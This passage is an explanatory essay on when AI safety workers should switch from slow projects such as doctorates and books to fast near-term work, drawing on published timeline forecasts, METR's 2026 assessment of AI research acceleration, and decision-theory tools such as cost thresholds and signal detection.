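# Switching AI safety work too early or too late: unequal costs and the evidence needed to switch

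## What it means to switch strategy, and why the evidence is noisy

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. It covers misuse by people and the possibility of misalignment, where very capable systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Engineers, academics, civil servants and campaigners all do this work, and their projects vary widely in how long they take to do any good.

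The difference matters because nobody knows how much time is left before AI becomes powerful enough to change the world. Someone who expects that within two years has little reason to start a ten-year project, while someone who expects it in the 2040s has little reason to abandon one. Anyone less certain has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to drop slow work for fast work.

### How soon the work pays off

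Safety work produces results fastest inside the companies that build the leading AI systems. A safety team there can test a model before release, add a monitor for its behavior, or tighten the security around it, and have the change in use within months.

Legislation takes a year or more. Somebody has to draft a bill, find sponsors and win the votes, and regulators then have to write detailed rules and hire people to enforce them.

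New research fields and new careers take longest, often five years or more. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord's examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* included completing a PhD, founding a research field, building a movement, rising through a government department and training students. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for readers. Fields take longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them.

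### Pivots, premature and late

A pivot is a deliberate move of people, money or public effort from work that produces results slowly to work that produces them soon, or back again. A doctoral student pivots by leaving a theoretical thesis to test models at an AI company, and a foundation pivots by ending its funding for doctorates to fund a campaign to pass a bill this year. If powerful AI starts to look further off, the same foundation may pivot back and fund doctorates again.

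A premature pivot is a switch to near-term work when powerful AI turns out to be far off, which is a false alarm in detection terms. A late pivot is a switch made too late for near-term work to have its full effect, which corresponds to a miss or a delay. Both definitions depend on how the world turns out, which the person switching does not yet know, so a premature pivot can still be a sensible decision. Someone may have good reason to switch based on a 40% chance that powerful AI will arrive soon, even if it then turns out to be far off.

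### Timelines are wide

The key event for this kind of planning is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to be seriously disrupted.

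A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when AI will transform the world. Timelines are called "short" if they place this soon and "long" if they place it a decade or more away, but the meanings of these terms have shifted. Ord recounts from an essay by Helen Toner that before ChatGPT, people who spoke of short timelines often meant 10 to 20 years, which now counts as long.

A single year conveys such a distribution badly. Ord shows this with the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading figure among those with short timelines, held in March 2026. Kokotajlo was predicting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. He thought arrival was as likely as not by 2030 (the median). His 80% interval, which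 excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The forecast is right-skewed because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now. This long tail makes the median later than the peak. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who assumed the next term because it is the most likely would be wrong almost two times in three.

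Ord's own distribution from the same date is wider. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and he gave it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. The two men were forecasting different events, so the eight-year gap between their medians does not exactly measure their disagreement.

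Small changes in how a question defines an event can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median date for machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, while the median for the similar-sounding full automation of all human occupations was 2116.

### How one group's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It publishes its forecasts with dates and reasons, so an outsider can follow each change of mind. It forecasts several milestones, and a date for one says little about another:

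- Automated Coder: AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

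The longest record of forecasts is for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the two men's statements up to January 2026, some of which use a looser definition than the present one. The April 2026 figures come from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they held the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
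|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |

The April 2025 row is for the group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding completely and then advances to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later.

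In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model, and its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Very little of that change came from new evidence about AI. For the superhuman coder, a predecessor of the Automated Coder milestone, the old model gave January 2027 with Lifland's median settings, and the new one gave December 2031. About two of the five years came from expecting AI to help less with research before that milestone, partly because the team had found a bug and a mistaken assumption about diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. Revised estimates of other quantities added the last year, and only 0.6 of that year reflected measured progress falling short of the team's expectations.

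METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured that progress. Its "time horizon" is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasters extend this trend, and their results depend heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and that the parameter for this effect could by itself move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049.

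Even past progress proved hard to score against forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, at around $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the forecast was 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%.

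The April 2026 update moved the forecasts earlier, after December's had moved them later. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New evidence accounted for more of the change than it had in December. Newly tested models had kept to the fast recent trend in time horizons, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. That last change was a judgement, and another forecaster could have seen the same model and kept the requirement at three years.

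In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, since three different methods now gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. Their medians ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), and Lifland's 80% interval still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The METR assessment of November 2026

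Less than three months later the group changed its mind more sharply than at any time since *AI 2027*. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small METR team had studied internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development.

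METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

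In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set in advance, without the company declaring it.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a seemingly modest doubling of the pace shortened so many timelines. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, so the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing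 power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra raises her estimate of the labour speed-up to about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. If better models then speed up labour further, progress compounds.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced on 10 November that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown in development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching that milestone before 2029 at only 50%. They estimated the part of the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times. Under their most aggressive August model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

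The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the same report and changed his forecast less. He thought the new forecasts went in the right direction but put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), such forecasts swing so much partly because, when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates makes a dramatic difference to the date. He also holds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails when 2027 passes without incident.

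Better measurement may not settle the matter soon. In its December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project worried that METR would have to stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because building and timing tasks becomes exponentially more expensive as the tasks get longer. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

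Suppose a student began a five-year doctorate in January 2026. Lifland's median forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was then January 2035, four years after the degree would end, and it had been getting later for most of a year. By November, he and his co-authors gave a 35 to 65% chance that the same milestone would arrive before 2028, when the student would be less than halfway through. The student would have to decide what to do while the best forecasts were moving by years within months, in both directions.

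## How unequal costs set the evidence threshold

Whether a doctoral student should leave a thesis for faster work depends on whether AI timelines turn out to be short or long. Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure whether a patient is ill, and they have a formula for how probable the illness must be before treatment is worth its risks. The student can use the same formula, which requires only an estimate of how bad each possible mistake would be.

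### Costing the two mistakes

"Short" and "long" first need a dividing line. An essay from June 2026, *Timelines to what?*, proposes dating timelines by when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of by what AI can do. That suits a planner, because work that matures after those decisions cannot influence them. Suppose the line is three years away. The student then faces four possible outcomes:

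| | Timelines are short | Timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | C_early |
| Stay | C_late | 0 |

C_early is the cost of switching too early, and C_late is the cost of staying with slow work when little time remains. Both are regrets, which measure how much worse things turn out than they would have under the best action in the same world. A cost of zero means only that the student had no better option, since AI may cause a catastrophe even if the student switches in time.

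In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) criticises a published table for bank loans that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 5 to approving a bad one. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the customer is, so the 1 is a missed profit while the 5 is a real loss. A bank that used the table would still approve the right loans, because the choice depends only on the difference between approving and refusing for each type of customer, but it would get its total profit wrong. Regrets about AI can likewise guide a choice between switching and staying, but their sum does not measure how well the world has turned out.

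### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that timelines are short. The rule follows in five steps:

1. Switching costs nothing if timelines are short and C_early if they are long, so its expected regret is (1 − p) × C_early.
2. Staying costs C_late if timelines are short and nothing if they are long, so its expected regret is p × C_late.
3. Switching is better when p × C_late is greater than (1 − p) × C_early.
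4. Moving every p to one side gives p × (C_early + C_late) > C_early.
5. The student should therefore switch when p > C_early / (C_early + C_late).

If switching too early and switching too late are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% probability that it is time to switch. If switching too early causes a loss of 1 and switching too late a loss of 4, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. At 20%, switching and waiting both have an expected regret of 0.8. These losses are illustrative, and whether switching too late is actually worse is a separate question.

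The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed the medical version in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) expresses it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Replacing B with C_late and H with C_early gives the student's formula.

When the threshold is low, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. With a 20% threshold, a student who thinks short timelines are 25% likely should switch, even though this means a 75% chance that the switch will prove premature.

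Using total costs instead of regrets can badly distort the threshold. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) reproduces a 1991 estimate of what mistakes cost in testing for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case cost $4,361, so the regret for a missed case was $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear cost $63, so the regret for a false alarm was $105. The regrets give a threshold of 5.5%. Using the total costs of $6,159 and $168 would give 2.7%, about half the correct figure.

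### How much evidence it takes to cross the threshold

Suppose the student starts with a 10% probability of short timelines, or odds of 1 to 9. The 20% threshold is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if timelines are short than if they are long. To move from 1/9 to 1/4, the student needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9/4, or 2.25.

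Modest evidence would meet this threshold, such as a benchmark result with a 45% chance of appearing in a short-timelines world and a 20% chance in a long-timelines one. Two independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would also be enough, because independent ratios multiply.

Pieces of evidence often aren't independent. Several AI forecasts extend the same METR measurements, so a student who counts each forecast as new evidence will count those measurements several times. A surprising result can also mislead. November's speed-up had less than a 4% chance under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August model, but that figure alone isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. If the chance was 4% under short timelines and 0.5% under long ones, the ratio would be 8. If it was 4% under both, the ratio would be 1, and the speed-up would not be evidence for either.

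The threshold also shows which updates can be ignored. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most updates to timelines make no difference to anyone with a strong project. The formula supports this for people far from the threshold. If the threshold is 20%, moving from 40% to 70% does not change the decision, but a modest piece of news could push someone at 15% over the threshold.

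### Signal detection theory

The student can use a threshold to decide when to act, but how often acting turns out to be right depends on how well the evidence separates the two worlds. The theory of this began in electronics. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and has to decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. They showed that the best receiver calculates the likelihood ratio of the voltage.

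The work came out of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), David Green and John Swets helped extend it into a general theory of how people detect and tell apart sounds and other stimuli. Their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became so standard that people in the field call it "Green and Swets".

Four of the theory's terms carry over directly:

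- Hit: switching when timelines are short.
- Miss: staying when timelines are short.
- False alarm: a premature pivot.
- Criterion: the strength of evidence at which the observer starts to switch.

A fifth term, sensitivity, describes the evidence itself. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains it with an invented example about glaucoma, a disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In the example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so any cut-off in that range will produce mistakes. Evidence from AI progress overlaps in the same way, because a year of fast progress can happen even if transformative AI is still decades off.

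Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence in the two worlds, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the evidence is useless for telling the worlds apart, and as d′ grows, the two distributions of evidence overlap less.

The best criterion is a likelihood ratio, β. Swets and colleagues credit the formula for it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. With regrets as the costs, it becomes:

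β = (probability of long timelines / probability of short timelines) × (C_early / C_late)

For the student, β is 9 × 1/4, or 2.25, the same ratio as before.

Hit and false-alarm rates also depend on how the evidence varies. The usual assumption is a normal curve of the same width in both worlds, centred on 0 if timelines are long and on d′ if they are short. The likelihood ratio then reaches β at an evidence score of (ln β)/d′ + d′/2. With d′ = 1 and β = 2.25, the student should switch at any score above 1.31. Scores that high occur about 38% of the time if timelines are short and about 9.5% of the time if they are long. With d′ = 2, the cut-off is 1.41, which gives about 72% hits and 8% false alarms. Kaivanto and Steel work through a very similar medical case with the same 10% starting probability and d′ of 1, but a β of 2, and get 42% hits and 11.6% false alarms.

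Changing the costs while keeping the 10% starting probability gives these rates:

| C_early to C_late | Threshold for p | Hits and false alarms, d′ = 1 | Hits and false alarms, d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 4% and 0.3% | 46% and 1.8% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 38% and 9.5% | 72% and 8% |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 69% and 31% | 84% and 16% |
| 1 to 20 | 5% | 90% and 62% | 92% and 27% |

Raising C_late increases both hits and false alarms. On a graph of hits against false alarms, each value of d′ has its own curve, and the cost ratio only determines the point on that curve. Better evidence shifts the whole curve. In the bottom row, both levels of evidence detect about nine in ten short-timelines worlds, but the weaker evidence produces more than twice as many false alarms.

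Swets and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which six general radiologists read breast images unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. Keeping the hit rate at 67% would instead have cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%, and changing the threshold alone could not have achieved either result.

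If the student with costs of 1 and 4 ignores the evidence and stays, their expected regret is 0.40. Using evidence with a d′ of 1 lowers this to 0.33, and using evidence with a d′ of 2 lowers it to 0.18. Even at a d′ of 2, about half of all switches would be premature. Studies like METR's are valuable because they can raise d′, which arguing about the costs cannot do.

Kaivanto and Steel point out that better evidence does not always reduce both kinds of mistake. With a d′ of 0.5, the student would rarely see evidence strong enough to act on, so the hit rate would be about 9% and the false alarm rate about 3%. Doubling d′ to 1 raises the false alarm rate to 9.5%. Expected regret still falls, because the extra hits reduce it by more than the extra false alarms increase it.

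### When the costs are uncertain or vary

C_early and C_late have to be estimated, and both differ from person to person. A student three months from finishing a degree loses more by leaving than a student in the first month, and gains little time. If C_early is 3 for the student about to finish and 1 for the new student, and C_late is 4 for both, their thresholds are 43% and 20%.

The evidence threshold can vary with the amount at stake. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the full amount of any fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2% on a legitimate one. It values catching a fraud at $20 and puts the cost of annoying an honest customer at $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%.

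Uncertainty about the costs is harder to deal with, but the student may not need exact figures. At p = 30%, switching is better whenever the cost of switching too late is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the cost of switching too early. Someone who is sure the ratio is above 3 doesn't need to work out whether it is 5 or 50. *Cost Curves* (2006), a paper on evaluating classifiers, quotes the similar point that knowing which side of a crossing point the cost ratio lies on can be enough to choose between two classifiers.

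### More than two worlds

Arrival in one year and arrival in three years both count as short, but they call for different plans. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each scenario from a strategy's leverage in it, meaning the strategy's expected impact if that scenario comes true. To extend the two-world rule to several possible arrival periods, the student multiplies each period's probability by the expected impact of switching minus that of staying, adds the results, and switches if the total is positive.

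Even with the same timelines, the decision to switch can depend on leverage. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast puts 28% on AI arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% on the next and 37% on everything later. Suppose switching gains 4 if AI arrives in the current term, makes no difference in the next and loses 1 after that. The expected gain is 0.28 × 4 − 0.37 = 0.75, so switching is better. But if AI arrives so soon that even fast work has little time to help, switching might gain only 1 in the current term. The expected gain is then 0.28 − 0.37 = −0.09, and the student should stay.

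Each world also has to be defined independently of the costs. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the medical formula fails for recurrent blood clots if doctors define the disease as the event that treatment should prevent, because they then count the harm in both the probability and the cost. A planner would make the same mistake by defining short timelines as those in which slow work is useless, then raising the probability of short timelines because so much slow work would be lost.

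### More than two actions

The student could also spend a few months finding out more. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added a similar option for doctors, who can order a test before deciding on treatment. They derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the higher one, and test in between.

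Suppose a careful check costs the student 0.1, including the delay, and correctly identifies short timelines 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. If switching too early costs 1 and switching too late costs 4, checking first is the best option when p, the probability of short timelines, is between about 9% and 44%. This range replaces the single threshold of 20%. The student would still need a rule for evidence that keeps arriving.

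Partial switches are also possible. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds for a graded series of actions. The student might learn to test AI models at 10%, spend half the week on that work at 20%, and leave the thesis only at 40%.

A group has still more options because its members can do different things. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about timelines matters even more for a community's whole portfolio of work than for one person's plans. The formula can still help the next person decide whether to switch. As more people move to fast work, each additional person usually adds less there and leaves a larger gap in slow work, so C_late falls, C_early rises and the threshold goes up.

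### When people disagree about the starting probability

Unlike doctors, who can often count how many patients have a disease, AI forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate the probability that transformative AI will arrive soon. Kaivanto and Steel quote the philosopher Heather Douglas's warning that when people dispute both their starting probabilities and how to read the evidence, even abundant evidence may never lead them to agree.

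With a threshold of 20%, someone who starts at 2% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12.25 to switch, and someone who starts at 5% needs 4.75. Anyone who starts above 20% should switch without new evidence. Two colleagues may therefore agree on how strong the new evidence is but disagree about switching because they started with different probabilities.

Stating the likelihood ratio separately from the starting probability shows where people disagree and when that disagreement stops mattering. Evidence with a ratio of 20 would move everyone who started above about 1.2% past the threshold, provided they agree on the ratio. If they dispute the ratio too, Douglas's warning still applies.

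### When enormous stakes swamp the evidence

The formula sets no upper limit on C_late, and a large enough value makes evidence about AI irrelevant in practice. For example, if someone judges human extinction to be at least a million times worse than an abandoned thesis and sets the costs at 1 and 1,000,000, the threshold falls to about one in a million. A student who started at 10% should then switch unless the evidence favoured long timelines by more than 100,000 to 1.

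Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. The man is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But the stranger can keep raising the promised reward, and if the man decides by multiplying rewards by their probabilities, a large enough promise will oblige him to hand over the wallet.

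When the starting probability is very low, the evidence threshold can stay strict even if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel apply a 1971 estimate that missing a case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. At the US rate of 5 cases per 10,000 people, and with a test whose d′ is 1, the best threshold catches 14% of cases and wrongly flags 1.6% of people without the disease. In the Lusaka province of Zambia, where the rate was 87 per 10,000, the same estimate gives a threshold that catches 96% of cases and wrongly flags 78% of people without the disease. For any fixed costs, a small enough probability keeps the threshold strict. Pascal's mugger gets around this by raising the stakes faster than the doubts grow.

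A better reply is that, by the definition of regret, C_late includes only the part of the cost of extinction that the student's switch would have prevented, which is tiny for one person. Kaivanto and Steel make the same point about a disease with no effective treatment, where missing the diagnosis does little harm however terrible the disease is.

The slow research may also help to prevent extinction if timelines are long. Suppose switching would lower the risk by four in a million in a short-timelines world, and staying would lower it by one in a million in a long one. Both costs are then proportional to the badness of extinction, so it cancels out of the formula and the threshold is 20% however large the stakes are. This argument fails if the thesis has nothing to do with safety, because C_early then includes only the lost degree and some lost knowledge. In that case the student has a strong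 reason to move to some kind of safety work, but long timelines would still favour slow safety work over fast.

Current forecasts are also high enough that the case for switching does not depend on tiny probabilities. In November, Lifland and his co-authors gave a range for the probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. At the low end of that range, 35%, switching is justified if being late is at least about 1.9 times as bad as switching too early. Anyone who can justify switching only by assuming that being late is a million times as bad should doubt that assumption first, since the same reasoning would require dropping everything for any other catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance.

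## What is lost when long research is abandoned

The cost of switching too early, C_early in the formula, is mostly the good that the abandoned work would have done given enough time. Some projects keep most of their value when they stop halfway, while others keep almost none.

### Why half a project can be worth very little

Suppose a team plans five years of safety tests on AI models, one batch a year. If it stops after three years, developers can still fix the problems found in the first three batches, so the work will have produced about three-fifths of its planned value.

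If a theory takes five steps and only the finished version can guide engineers, stopping after the third step leaves them with nothing to use. Such work is serial, meaning each step must be finished before the next can begin, so extra staff cannot make up for a late start.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, spent years on research that its leaders thought had to be done in sequence. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, calls this work "deconfusion" because it lets people think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He argued that some confusions about AI cannot clear up until others have. He expected most of the benefit to come only if the research eventually succeeded and gave AI developers principles they could apply.

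A team also knows things it has not written down. Soares gives the example of Michael Faraday, who could pass on his intuitions about electromagnetism only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later turned those intuitions into a few equations. Before its newer projects, MIRI could speed up its own research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. When such a team breaks up, its sense of which ideas are worth pursuing may disappear, even though its papers survive.

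C_early depends on the result a team gives up by stopping and the time it saves. It excludes the years already spent, because the team cannot get them back either way. A team that stops a serial project one year before the end loses the whole result to save one year. If the project was going to fail, the team loses nothing by stopping, however long the project has run.

### Whether the work would finish in time

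Long work also loses its value if transformative AI arrives first. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of a book, which needs about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at 1 in 5, so the book would keep about 80% of the value he would have given it if he had ignored AI timelines.

Less optimistic figures give a different answer. The last column here assumes that a quick project would keep all of its value:

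| Chance of transformative AI within five years | Value the book keeps | How many times better than the quick project the book must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |

A book that would do three times as much good as the best quick project is still worth writing if it has a 50% chance of coming too late, but not if that chance is 80%. Ord made his estimate before METR's November assessment. The lower part of the table probably applies to anyone who accepts the much shorter timelines that Lifland and his co-authors adopted after that assessment, although they forecast a slightly different milestone from Ord's.

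The calculation treats the book as worthless if AI arrives first, although a book that came out after three years might have some influence before AI arrived. Ord says AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now and favors quick projects. If that doubled the value of the quick project, the book would have to be 2.5 times as good, even with only a 20% chance that AI arrives first. He thinks this effect sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

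Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce benefits, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He reasons that the best option is often several times better than the second best. He offers no data for the guess, and shorter timelines would lower the fraction.

Toby Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He finished it, and readers now tell him that it led them to work on the largest risks. That influence could have been lost if he had abandoned the book. For a while afterwards he thought there was no time for another book, but he has since decided that he gave that argument too much weight.

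### Benson-Tilsen's case for slower work

The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the field puts too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and put his median at around 2075. He expected AGI to need several more major ideas about intelligence, many depending on earlier ones, and thought adding researchers could barely speed up such a sequence.

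His argument about funding does not depend on those numbers. Suppose everyone agrees, correctly, that AGI is 70% likely within ten years. Each funder supports the few projects at the top of its list, all of which produce results within ten years. A project that would help in 30 years gets no money, although a 30% chance of longer timelines would justify some. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders conclude that there are no good ones.

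This argument holds only if fast projects have diminishing returns, so that another fast project does less good than the first slow one. That is plausible in a crowded field, but Benson-Tilsen gives no figures for how the field divides its money. Ord suspects the same imbalance and admits it is hard to see the whole portfolio. The argument also doesn't determine how much slow work to fund, and the right amount falls as long timelines become less likely.

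Benson-Tilsen debated AGI timelines with Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would produce AGI by then.

Demski pointed out that AI companies had twice changed how they trained models in recent years, first by adding human feedback and then by training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He expected more such changes. AI could bring them about without being very creative, by taking over the laborious parts of research and leaving engineers more time to think. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can also fail and try again, while a safety failure with a superintelligent system might be final.

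Benson-Tilsen replied that the missing ideas need "deep context and long struggle", and that ten times as much spare time would not produce ten times as many ideas. He agreed that AI could speed up the companies' existing work but doubted that this work led to AGI. METR's later findings support Demski on the pace of research but do not settle the dispute, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Benson-Tilsen's doubts were about original ideas. He based those doubts on the models of mid-2025.

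By Ord's method, slow work that would pay off in 2030 keeps about 40% of its value on Demski's forecast and at least 90% on Benson-Tilsen's. But Demski's forecast was unstable. He said his median was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. A researcher who switched projects after every such change in forecast would not finish long projects.

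### When it pays to wait

Long projects that need a lot of engineering may be worth postponing, even if there is time to finish them, because AI is making research code faster to write. This argument is based on the "wait calculation" from space travel, in which a probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2025 could arrive after one that leaves in 2040 because the later probe would have a better engine.

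Suppose the coding time for any project halves every year, and a project would take three years with today's tools. If the team waits a year and uses the tools available then, the project takes 18 months. The team finishes in two and a half years, six months earlier than if it had started at once and kept its old tools.

But a research team can adopt better tools partway through a project, unlike a probe, which keeps the engine it launched with. If the team starts now and adopts better tools as they appear, it finishes in about 19 months. If it waits a year and then does the same, it needs only about 12 months of work, about seven fewer, but finishes about five months later. Waiting is worthwhile if the team has something more urgent to do in the meantime.

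The argument is strongest for projects that mainly involve building software or running experiments. It also applies to studies of how to attack a particular AI model, since the results may be out of date once developers replace the model. It is weak for research agendas and policy proposals, because other people need time to take them up, and for projects that researchers do partly to gain skill.

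Serial theory is a harder case. When AI mostly helped with coding, waiting did little to speed up a theorist. If AI can do more of the thinking, each step gets shorter and the argument for waiting begins to apply to theory too. Cotra's estimate that research labor at Anthropic had sped up about tenfold suggests that AI already helps with far more than typing code. But a team that waits still needs to know which problems to give the AI, and it may learn this from earlier theoretical work.

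### What MIRI gave up

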